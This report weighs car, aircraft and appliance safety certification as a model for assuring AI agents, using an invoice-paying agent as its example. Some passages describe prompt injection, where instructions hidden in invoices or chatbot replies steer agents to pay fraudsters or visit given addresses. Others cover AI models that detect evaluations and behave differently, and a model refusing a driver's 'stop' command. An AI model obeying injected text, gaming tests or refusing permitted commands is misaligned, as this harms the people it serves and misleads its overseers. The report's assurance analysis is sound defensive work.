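# Product Safety Certification as a Model for Assuring Autonomous AI Systems

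## What certification shows, and what the comparison with cars claims

Product safety certification is a formal statement, made after an examination, that a product meets a published standard. Electrical appliances, aircraft parts, children's toys and cars all go through some version of it. Several groups now propose extending it to artificial intelligence, including AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps, choosing their own actions and using tools such as a web browser, a database or a bank account. Advocates often point to cars. Few buyers understand how brakes work, yet they drive with reasonable confidence because a car must meet safety standards before it goes on sale. Whether certification could justify similar confidence in an agent depends on what a certificate establishes and how closely an agent resembles a car.

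### Certificates and grounds for confidence

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides certification into stages. The starting point is a standard, which lists requirements. A laboratory, inspector or auditor examines the product and records evidence. Someone then decides whether the evidence shows that the product meets the requirements and, if it does, issues a statement saying so. Later checks, which may include testing samples bought in shops, keep the statement valid.

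Either the maker or an independent body can issue the statement. International standards reserve the word "certification" for statements by an independent body. This report uses it for both, because car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a maker's own declaration suits products whose defects would do little harm, or markets where penalties and recalls can deal with defective products.

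A certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. Certifying the pot to a standard that covers only the electrical safety of the cord does not show that the whole pot is electrically safe, because the standard leaves out the heating element. A statement of conformity is also not by itself a legal guarantee, according to a note in the international vocabulary that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces.

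Assurance is a broader idea than certification. It means giving justified grounds for confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. ISO's *Systems and software engineering*, the international vocabulary standard on the subject, describes assurance in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A test result is evidence, but it takes an argument to connect that result to a claim about use, and most of the difficulty with AI agents is in that argument. The standard also excludes services operated and managed on an ongoing basis, so it doesn't cover an agent running on a vendor's servers.

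A component is a part of a larger system, such as a brake, a language model, a filter, or one agent in a group. The system is the whole arrangement as people use it, including its tools, users and surroundings. The boundary between them is partly a choice. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns that treating a large AI model as a single component lumps together a vast number of parts, inputs and human decisions.

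### An agent that pays invoices

A company might use a language model to summarize invoices. The model returns one short summary for each invoice, and a clerk reads it, catches or misses any error, and decides what to do. The same model becomes an AI agent when the company connects it to the company mailbox, order records and bank, and gives it the job of paying the bills. The rest of this report uses that agent as its example.

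Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists the parts of such a system in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The central part is the model, which interprets inputs and plans the next step. The instructions are standing text in ordinary language, such as "pay any invoice that matches an order, and ask the finance manager about anything above $5,000". Memory holds information from earlier work, such as each supplier's bank details. Tools let the agent take actions such as opening mail, looking up orders and sending money. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and within what limits. IMDA also lists the protocols that connect models to tools, the filters and human approvals that constrain the agent, and the logs that record its actions. The surroundings are the suppliers who write the invoices, the staff who answer the agent's questions,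 the bank, and anyone seeking money they are not owed.

Two agents built on the same model can pose very different risks. IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how much it decides for itself how to proceed. The invoice agent's autonomy depends a good deal on where people step in. A manager might approve every payment, approve only those above a preset amount, or audit the records afterwards.

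Acting over many steps changes the testing problem too. An early mistake carries into later steps. In IMDA's example, an agent invents a stock figure, which later leads to a wrong reorder. An agent that picks one of five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰ possible sequences, or nearly ten million. Varying the inputs, such as the wording of an invoice, adds more cases, so testers can only sample them. The same input can also produce different behaviour on different runs, so IMDA recommends repeating each test.

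### The car and the dealer's word

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), published by the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, makes a strong form of the comparison with cars. It starts with a car whose maker followed every good practice. The car deserves trust, but the buyer has to know that it does, and the dealer's word is not enough. Buyers rely instead on established standards, tests, and certificates that a car earns only by passing those tests. After the sale, people record incidents until the model is retired. The paper then asks the reader to replace the car with an AI system.

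This is a better argument than the slogan that AI should have crash tests. It does not require buyers to understand the machine, which matters because even AI's makers cannot fully explain it. It relies on performance on the road as well as checks before sale. It also identifies a real market failure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues draw on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons": when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones with the same advertising, they discount every seller's claims, and a firm that spends money on safety earns nothing for it. An independent signal would fix that, and the paper proposes a certification scheme to provide one.

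Software even has an advantage over cars here, though the paper does not emphasize it. Copies of a model file are identical, whereas an inspector who examines a few cars from a production line has to infer that the others came out the same.

The history of cars can also support a warning against adopting only product testing for AI. Kroll and colleagues recall Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at any Speed* (1965), which attacked the industry's habit of treating crashes as isolated events and blaming reckless drivers. Nader presented car safety as a problem with no single fix, for which responsibility was spread across society. On that reading, vehicle testing was the smaller part of what made cars safer.

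The comparison makes two claims. The first is that standards, tests and follow-up justify confidence in cars among people who cannot check for themselves. The second is that AI systems resemble cars in the respects that make those methods work. Few people dispute the first claim. The second is the crux, and it needs to be broken into parts.

### Five conditions for relying on a test

A test takes place on one occasion, in one setting, so its result supports a claim about use only if several conditions hold. The checklist below is original to this report, and later sections apply it to each case.

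1. **The item tested is the item used.** Current practice with AI often fails here. Papakonstantinou and colleagues find that evaluators almost everywhere examine a model's outputs, while results in use also depend on access controls, safeguards and the organisation around the model. A high score for the model inside the invoice agent leaves the payment tool and the $5,000 limit unexamined. Older industries have made the same mistake. Boeing, as Kroll and colleagues recount, argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for its use in the 737 MAX-8. In the new aircraft the subsystem had key differences, which nobody communicated to the pilots. Fatal accidents followed.

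2. **Its uses are bounded and known.** A standard for water pipes can set the pressure that a pipe must withstand, because a pipe has a narrow job. Agents vary. IMDA contrasts an agent that chooses among a few predefined tools with one that operates a computer through its screen, and so can do whatever a person could do there. The invoice agent sits near the narrow end, although strangers write much of what it reads.

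3. **Its components meet at specified interfaces.** An interface is the point where one part hands something to another, as a plug does to a socket. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute the safety of air traffic control to this kind of design: its planners divided the airspace into separate sectors and kept the handovers between them few and tightly controlled. The parts of an agent mostly exchange ordinary text. An invoice reaches the model as words, just as the company's instructions do, and a line such as "our bank details have changed, pay today" may work as a command. This is a practical worry. When Google and Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate computers, they planted harmful instructions in a chatbot's replies, and in some runs the agent went to the web addresses it was given. Safeguards may interact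 badly as well. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) raises the possibility that filters, monitors and identity checks together produce behaviour that nobody would see by analysing each alone, though it offers this as a reason to look and not as a finding.

4. **Changes are controlled.** A test before release captures one moment. IMDA warns that in a complex agent system small modifications can cascade, and recommends deciding in advance which changes trigger a review: a new model, an altered tool, a shift in the business. Some changes to the invoice agent would be easy to catch this way. Others would not, since its memory grows with every invoice and no one has to edit anything for its behaviour to shift.

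5. **It does not behave differently because it is being tested.** A brake disc cannot tell a test track from a road. Some AI models can tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the international report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Papakonstantinou and colleagues draw the uncomfortable consequence that tests may understate risk most for the very systems that most need scrutiny. More testing of the same kind would not help much with that.

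Cars do not meet all of these conditions perfectly, since tyres wear and owners tow loads that the maker never had in mind. The comparison only requires the conditions to hold well enough for follow-up on the road to catch the remaining problems. Papakonstantinou and colleagues name several shortcomings of AI testing and propose certifying deployed systems over time, instead of models before release. This is sensible, but it gives the certifier a much larger job than a crash laboratory has.

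### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

A system may cause harm even if every component passes good tests. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives the best-known explanation of why in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012).

Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers often conflate. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes worked as designed, but that was not enough to prevent the collision.

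Her clearest case is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told to assume that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut off the descent engines and the craft crashed. Both the legs and the software met their specifications, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented the crash.

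The invoice agent could fail in the same way. A fraudster posing as a real supplier sends a notice with a new account number. The reading tool extracts the number accurately, and memory stores it as the latest, as its specification requires. When an invoice arrives that matches a genuine order for $4,800, the payment tool sends the money to the account on file. The approval rule isn't triggered because the sum is below $5,000. The agent has paid the fraudster, even though each part would still pass its own test.

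A system can also be safe but unreliable. An invoice agent that stops and asks for help on every third invoice is unreliable, but it may be safe. Having it finish more invoices unaided could make it more reliable but less safe. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and that engineers have to control safety at the system level.

Some go further and hold that "safe" cannot describe a component at all. Leveson writes that statements about the safety of a valve are meaningless without information about where the valve sits. The software engineer Jeffrey Snover applies this to AI in an undated essay, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, arguing that only systems can be safe or unsafe. A hard disk holding the only copy of a hospital's records makes the system unsafe, while the same disk may be fine if the records are also replicated in several cities.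 A model poses little danger, however capable it is, if it can only output "hot dog" or "not hot dog", but the same model could be dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in an emergency room without a doctor.

A defender of component testing can accept nearly all of this, since competent people don't treat a test of a part as a verdict on the whole. Aviation rules separate the two. According to *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, authorisation for an aircraft part means that the part meets a minimum performance standard. Installing it requires a separate approval against the requirements for that particular aircraft model. The test of the part is still useful, because whoever judges the installation needs to know how the part behaves. Snover in fact asks for more component testing, on the grounds that a disk comes with measured error rates, whereas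 AI models come with "categories of concern, not engineering inputs".

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Leveson allows in a footnote that a component's safety is undefined "except in a specific environment", so a component could still be called safe for a particular use under particular conditions. The defender's position is weaker when applied to agents. Snover's hot dog system is safe because its outputs are so restricted, whereas people buy agents because they can do many things. The less the surrounding system constrains the model, the more safety depends on the model's own behaviour, and on tests that may not predict it. A certificate for the invoice agent's model would be like the authorisation for the aircraft part. Someone would still have to approve the installation with this company's bank access, payment limit and suppliers.

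## Ordinary car standards: approving components and approving the vehicle

Someone must certify or approve the finished car as well as its parts. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In the European Union, a government authority must approve a car's design before anyone may sell the car. Approved parts are not enough in either system, although the European one comes closer to accepting them as enough than one might expect.

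### The maker's word in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These set a minimum level of performance (NHTSA, 2020), and the law requires them to be practicable and objective. NHTSA does not approve cars or their components. Its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must use "reasonable care" in deciding that a car complies. The manufacturer then attaches a label near the driver's door stating that the car meets every applicable standard.

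A maker exercising reasonable care may base a certificate on engineering analysis or computer simulation as well as on physical tests, according to SEMA, a trade association for makers of car accessories. NHTSA later tests some vehicles and equipment to check whether the makers were right.

For example, one brake standard covered by the label requires the vehicle to stop within set distances from set speeds, stay stable while braking in a curve, and stop even when part of the brake system or the power assistance has failed. These tests require a whole vehicle and can't be run on a brake disc alone. NHTSA warns manufacturers that running only its listed tests does not guarantee compliance.

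Some parts have their own standards, including tyres, brake hoses, brake fluid, seat belts, lamps and windows. The hose maker certifies the hose, but the car maker must still certify the car. Brake discs have no standard of their own, so they need no certificate, but their maker must still recall them if they turn out to have a safety defect. Because that duty is separate from the standards, a car can comply with all of them and still be recalled. The maker has five working days to tell NHTSA about a defect and usually has to repair it for free.

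The American rule most useful for AI is an obscure one about vehicles that several companies build in stages. A firm may buy a chassis, complete with engine, steering and brakes, and put an ambulance body on it. The chassis maker must list every applicable standard in a document and state for each one that the vehicle will conform, that it will not, or that conformity cannot be determined. The firm that finishes the ambulance takes legal responsibility for whatever it installs and certifies the completed vehicle under its own name. A company that builds an invoice agent on another company's language model is in roughly the same position.

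### Approval by an authority in Europe

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a national authority certifies a type of vehicle after a designated laboratory has tested representative samples. The regulation also lets an authority approve a component, such as a lamp, independently of any vehicle. The authority can approve a "separate technical unit" only in relation to specified types of vehicle. It can also approve a system, which is a set of devices that together perform a function in the vehicle.

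A maker may collect these certificates one at a time and present the full set when it applies for approval of the whole vehicle. Described this way, the procedure seems to rely on the inference that enough good parts make a good car, which safety engineers such as Nancy Leveson warn against.

The regulation blocks that inference in two places. Some components work only with other parts, and their certificates must state the conditions for fitting them. The authority must check those conditions when it approves the vehicle. It must also refuse any type it finds to pose a serious risk, even if the type meets every requirement. Lawmakers would have no reason to include this duty if they thought the requirements were complete.

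Most of the time, though, the list of required approvals is probably enough to show that a car is safe, because a new hatchback closely resembles earlier ones and engineers have had a century of crashes from which to learn what the list should contain. Nobody has a comparable list of approvals for AI agents.

The maker must also report any change to the particulars in the approval file. The authority then decides whether to revise the file without new tests, extend the approval after further tests, or require a new approval. For the invoice agent, this procedure would cover a replacement model or a higher payment limit, but not the steady growth of its memory.

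Car makers have also gamed their tests. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it. The European Union wrote the 2018 regulation after "recent problems" had exposed weaknesses in type approval, according to its preamble, as reproduced by EU Monitor. Authorities can now demand whatever access to a car's software and algorithms they consider necessary. When they recheck cars from the factory, they must choose test values at random from any range the procedure allows. Evaluators of AI models could borrow both measures, although reading a car's software is much easier than reading a language model.

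### Rating a hazard under ISO 26262

A stopping test shows that the brakes worked that day, but not whether the electronics behind them will keep working or what will happen when they fail. To address those risks, the industry uses ISO 26262, an international standard on functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The standard is voluntary in the United States, but United Nations rules on brakes and steering require manufacturers to show approval authorities documents that closely match those ISO 26262 calls for, as Ellims (2025) pointed out to fellow safety engineers in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

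Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, worked through the early stages of the standard for ordinary brakes with antilock and stability control. They took these steps:

1. **Define the system.** They drew a boundary around the brakes and listed the connections to the engine, the steering and features such as cruise control.
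2. **Find the hazards.** They found nine at the level of the vehicle, including too little braking and braking that nobody asked for.
3. **Describe the driving situations.** Combining speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians gave 201 of them.
4. **Rate each hazard.** They rated it in the various situations and kept the worst result.
5. **Set safety goals.** These state what the system must prevent. There were eight, because two of the hazards were similar enough to share one.
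6. **Trace the causes.** They identified 722.
7. **Write requirements for the system and its components.** There were 198. They drew on strategies such as falling back to plain mechanical braking after a serious electronic fault and warning the driver.

The fourth step produces an automotive safety integrity level. The levels run from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous engineering. A further class, "QM", sits below A and covers hazards that ordinary quality management can handle. The level depends on judgements of severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how likely the driving situation is. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the people involved could hardly avoid the harm.

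Suppose a car is moving in heavy traffic at 110 km/h when its brake controller applies full pressure, though the driver has not touched the pedal. A lorry could hit the car from behind and kill the occupants, so the severity is S3. Drivers may well spend more than a tenth of their time in such traffic, so the exposure is E4. Neither driver has time to do much about it, so the controllability is C3. Together, these ratings give level D, which Becker and colleagues also assign to unintended braking.

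The standard sets out the levels in a table, but the table reduces to addition. Leaving aside the zero classes, add the three class numbers:

S + E + C = 3 + 4 + 3 = 10

A total of 10, which only one combination reaches, gives D; 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A potentially fatal hazard can therefore get a modest level if the situation is rare. Becker and colleagues consider a driver who swerves and brakes hard at high speed while a fault keeps stability control from activating. They rate this hazard S3, E2 and C3, which adds up to 8, or level B.

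A component's level depends partly on what analysts assume about the rest of the car. They gave unintended turning only a B as a brake fault because they assumed that the driver could still steer. The same hazard might get a higher level as a steering fault, because the driver might not be able to steer out of it. The rating also depends partly on judgment. For unintended acceleration, one analyst chose C2 and another chose C3 for the same situation, and they never resolved the disagreement.

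Only 51 of the 722 causes were software errors. Another 162 were hazardous interactions with components elsewhere in the vehicle, and 200 were external disturbances. Those two groups make up half the list, though a count of causes doesn't measure how often each occurs. The analysts asked whether a braking request from, say, the cruise control would reach the brakes intact, but not whether the cruise control had been right to send it.

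### Components for a car that nobody has designed yet

The procedure starts from a vehicle, but a supplier such as a chip maker may sell the same product to a dozen car makers and know little about any of their cars. ISO 26262 therefore lets suppliers develop a component as a "safety element out of context", and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) gives guidance on this. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier makes justified assumptions about the missing safety goals, architecture and operating conditions, and designs the component to fit them.

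The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car that will use the component. It might assume that the chip will sit in a brake controller, that the relevant hazard has level D, and that other parts of the car will check messages for corruption. The chip maker Renesas gives that last kind of protection as a typical assumption. Before fitting the component, the integrator (the company that puts the parts together) compares these assumptions with the actual car. Embitel, an engineering firm, describes checks of the requirements, the architecture and the integrity level. If an assumption does not match the car, the engineers have to work out what the mismatch affects.

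Computer scientists have a formal version of this, the assume-guarantee contract, in which a component promises something provided its surroundings meet stated assumptions.

The comparison is the weak point. If a car maker leaves out the message checks, the chip still works exactly as its supplier tested it, but the supplier's safety analysis assumed those checks and no longer matches the car. *Safety Element out of Context*, an engineering paper, discussed as early as 2012 how difficult it is to divide this work among car makers, their direct suppliers and chip makers, even though these companies have decades of practice at working together.

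### Aircraft parts and appliance parts

Other industries make a similar distinction between approving a part and approving the whole. The FAA's authorisation of an aircraft part, for example, covers its design and production but not its installation.

UL, an American safety certification company, uses two marks. Its "Recognized Component" mark goes on parts such as switches, motors and power supplies that a factory will build into a larger product. According to UL Solutions' *The UL Component Recognition Classification*, each recognized component comes with conditions of acceptability, such as the type of housing or a temperature limit, and using the component outside them can void the certification. A finished product needs the separate "Listed" mark. For example, UL can verify that the conditions hold for a contactor, an electrically operated switch, only once it is inside an end product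 (UL, 2014).

Under all of these regimes, approved parts are not enough to show that the whole product is safe. But UL Solutions notes that component approval can reduce repeat testing of the end product.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a car can also cause harm when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, an automatic braking system might mistake the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and stop the car suddenly on a motorway, even though the camera, software and brakes all perform as specified. To the driver behind, this would look the same as the brake fault rated D above, but an engineer would find no broken part.

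ISO published a separate standard, ISO 21448, to cover this gap. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning freedom from harm caused by a design's limits or by misuse the maker could have foreseen. Makers have to search for situations that expose those limits, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The search could go on indefinitely, so they also have to decide when they have done enough.

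Much of the harm people worry about from AI agents involves no malfunction, as when the invoice agent pays $4,800 to a fraudster's account.

Older standards also assume a human driver. The US standard for car brakes, No. 135, measures stopping distance from the moment a foot applies force to the brake control, according to the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International, but a computer sends the brakes an electronic message instead. Driverless cars now have their own rules, including UN Regulation No. 185, but researchers have also been connecting language models to cars with a person behind the wheel.

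### A language model that takes driving orders

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover examined whether anyone could show that such an arrangement is acceptably safe. They separate "upstream" assurance of the general-purpose model, which the provider controls, from "downstream" assurance of the model in a particular vehicle, which the car maker has to deliver. With earlier kinds of machine learning, a car maker could insist on good practice from data collection to final testing, but it has no such control over a model that a large AI company trained on text from the web.

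This makes the language model a component out of context in a stronger sense than the chip, whose supplier at least assumed it would be used in a car.

Feakins and colleagues ran Talk2Drive, an open-source research system, in a sandbox away from traffic to see what could go wrong. A speech recogniser turns the driver's words into text, a language model chooses a command, and a script carries it out. The researchers tested four models. For each one, they spoke 30 instructions into a laptop's microphone, with ten for motorway scenarios, ten for junctions and ten for parking.

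| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Agreement with a keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105 s | 19 of 30 |

At 100 km/h a car travels about 28 metres per second, so it covers about 50 metres during the fastest model's average delay. Speech recognition alone took more than a second on average, and a faster model would not shorten that step.

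The last column is less informative than it looks because it counts agreement with the keyword rule, which is a crude baseline. The rule answers "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane, and all four models were counted as agreeing because they gave the same answer. Feakins and colleagues rightly do not treat these figures as accuracy.

The individual failures are more useful. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. Providers train models to refuse some requests, and a mistaken refusal in a chat window delays the user by only a few seconds. In another run, the recogniser returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 ordered a change to the left lane. A recogniser with a good average error rate and a model that handles clean sentences well could each pass their own tests, but nothing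 between them stopped an empty message from becoming a driving order.

Feakins and colleagues offer this only as proof that such failures can happen, and it is thin evidence of how often they do. Each model had its own live recording, so differences in speech recognition make the models harder to compare. Newer models have since replaced all four. A driver who still has a brake pedal can also brake when the model refuses a "stop" command. If a missed stop were severe and the situation common, controllability for a driver with a pedal might be C1 and the level B. For a passenger with no pedal, controllability would be C3 and the level D. The same model with the same fault would therefore need much stronger safety evidence in a car without a pedal.

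Feakins and colleagues also drew up a safety argument, a tree in which narrower claims and then evidence support each broad claim. The top claim concerns the model-controlled feature in its vehicle. They trace one hazard, delayed steering, through two branches. The first concerns value alignment, which roughly means that the system acts in line with human values and intentions. Its supporting claims are that the car maker chose a suitable model, evaluated it in context and fitted guardrails. The second concerns delay and relies on computing hardware, the choice of model and continued testing. Both branches end in claims that the researchers mark as incomplete. In the first, for instance, it remains unclear how a safety monitor would work.

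They looked to two standards to fill those gaps. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's document on AI in road vehicles, gives value alignment a few short sections and suggests five methods:

- adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour
- an ethical framework
- value specification, which for a language model mostly means written instructions
- reward modelling, which trains the model towards outputs that people prefer
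- robustness testing

A car maker can carry out some of these, but reward modelling is expensive and is generally done by the provider. Written instructions work only if the model obeys them, which other researchers have compared to "a fox guarding the henhouse". ISO 21448 covers delay, but Feakins and colleagues find its existing solutions incomplete for language models, whose slowest answers can take far longer than their average ones. They add that no existing standard has guidance for engineers on what to do if a model's picture of the road does not carry over from one moment to the next.

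Refusing to stop could be called a failure of values, but it could equally be called an ordinary limit of the design and handled under ISO 21448. The label matters more because neither standard offers a test that settles the question.

Some safety engineers doubt that models of this kind can meet the older standards. In the message that Ellims was answering, Peter Ladkin wrote that nobody he knew who was working on the next edition of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard on functional safety, could see how a deep neural network would satisfy the software requirements. He said many of them were instead writing rules for enclosing such networks inside critical systems. ISO 26262 is also under revision, and UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) put the new edition, with updates for AI, in 2027 at the earliest.

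### What a model provider could write down

Model providers could meanwhile copy the chip makers and state their assumptions. For the model inside the invoice agent, the list might begin like this:

| The provider's statement | What the integrator could do about it |
|---|---|
| These results apply to one named version of the model. | Check the version on every call, and repeat the tests before accepting a new one. |
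| Under a stated load, 99.9% of answers arrive within ten seconds. | Measure the delay, and hold the payment when an answer is late. |
| The input is text in one of the listed languages and is never empty. | Reject anything else before it reaches the model. |
| The model may refuse, or return an unusable answer, at any step. | Pay nothing and ask a member of staff. |
| The model's output does not move money by itself. | Have a separate program compare the payee and amount with the order. |
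| Text from outsiders contains no instructions to the model. | Nothing reliable, because strangers write the invoices. |

The first five are ordinary engineering. A check on the third would have kept Talk2Drive from responding to silence with a lane change. An integrator could test each of the five without knowing how the model works inside, which is important because the provider is unlikely to disclose that.

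The last is different because it is easy to write but false in use. The provider could instead promise that the model ignores any instruction in an invoice, and publish how often it did so in tests. But a fraudster chooses the wording after seeing what fails, so the rate in use could be much worse than in the tests. The provider might do better to copy the chassis maker and write, for that line, that conformity cannot be determined. The company would then know it has to limit the damage itself, for example by phoning a supplier on a number it already holds before accepting new bank details.

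## Driverless cars: the 2026 United Nations rules

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the American brake standard's requirement for hand or foot controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances. The standard does not cover whether a car brakes "appropriately given a specific driving scenario" (NHTSA, quoted in Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026). NHTSA treats that as a separate question about the automated driving system, the hardware and software that together do all of the driving.

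Vehicle standards used to deal with the machine, while driving tests, licences and traffic police dealt with the driver. When software drives, how well it drives is a property of the product, so whoever certifies the product has to judge the driving.

The most developed attempt to do so comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body where governments agree on vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It also amended roughly 90 older regulations so they would still apply to cars without driver controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

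### What a manufacturer has to show

Both texts cover systems that can do all of the driving within stated conditions, including those that hand control back to a person when those conditions end. They exclude driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft rules, a company that wants to run robotaxis in one city would first have to describe the operating conditions: the area, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. It would also need a safety management system, the set of roles and procedures it uses to handle safety from development through to use on the road. Auditors from inside and outside the company would check that system periodically.

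The company then gathers evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can run a scene in which a child steps out from behind a parked van ten thousand times, but the results depend on how accurately it models the child, the sensors and the tyres. The company therefore has to show that its simulation tools are credible and explain their limits.

All of this goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The authority reviews it and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. Cars in service must record safety-related data, and the company must investigate and report incidents and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards.

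Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This account comes from the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

Industry had already taken this approach in UL 4600, a voluntary American standard published in 2020. It requires a safety case from developers of autonomous products but sets no pass mark for driving. The UN texts add a government reviewer and legal duties after release.

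### A benchmark without a number

The performance requirements are less precise than a brake standard and describe good driving in general terms. Under one of them, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The overall benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, but Sidley notes that the text sets no quantitative limits.

A company could model that driver in several ways. It might use the crash record of ordinary motorists, including drunk and distracted ones, or work out how quickly an attentive person would brake in a given situation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed wording for the official guidance. Under that wording, the manufacturer chooses the approach and must explain its choice, and no approach is presumed to be better. Two companies could therefore win approval by outperforming different models of a human driver. Consumer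 Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it.

A numerical standard would have its own problems, because developers would tune their cars to the test, and a list of tests short enough to run would omit most road situations. Definitions are also hard to settle. When the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, some of the forum's experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting.

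The newest driving software is harder to assure. An "end-to-end" system uses one AI model for the whole task, from seeing the road to deciding what to do. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan told the forum's working group in October 2026 that people can see little of how the model decides and may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed studying whether such systems need their own requirements. Engineers can still base a safety case on the behaviour of the whole car, but they can no longer trace a hazard from one module to the next, as they do with brakes.

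Much will depend on how well reviewers assess these arguments. A guidance document dated 13 November 2026 is meant to help them. It covers the structure of a safety case, the evidence for each requirement, and monitoring after release. The forum could adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

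### Where the rules have legal force

Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. Once it takes effect, a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without a second approval. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July 2026 gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote.

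Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a different agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada. The June vote established it, but only as a template that each country must write into its own law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China told the forum's experts in January that its national rule builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

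The American delegation supported the text, but the text is hard to reconcile with self-certification against objective standards, because a manufacturer cannot objectively measure whether a vehicle is "free from unreasonable risk." Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, described a different plan in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency would list "behavioral competencies" and write a test for each, so that a manufacturer could "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. Meanwhile, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments on these topics until July 2027.

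### The American bill

Congress may require safety cases anyway. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), introduced in February, would forbid anyone to sell an automated driving system without one. By the end of September 2027, NHTSA would have to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of a system. The case would have to describe the hardware and software, the operating conditions and the hazard analysis, and explain how the car meets a list of competencies, such as recognising the limits of its operating conditions and responding to school buses. The bill's definitions don't specify what counts as a new version, which matters for software that changes many times a year.

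The manufacturer would give the safety case to NHTSA "upon request". The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that Ralph Nader helped to found, objects that companies would not have to submit their cases routinely. Manufacturers do not routinely send NHTSA their brake test results either, and supporters could answer that American car certification has always worked this way. But NHTSA can check a brake certificate by buying the car and testing its brakes, while someone has to read a safety case to find gaps in its argument. Consumer Reports raised the same worry about any American version of the UN rules, and asked for independent assessment so that safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations".

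The bill makes this more serious because it would stop states from banning the sale of a driverless car whose maker had developed a safety case, even if no official had read the safety case. States would keep their traffic laws, and injured people could still sue.

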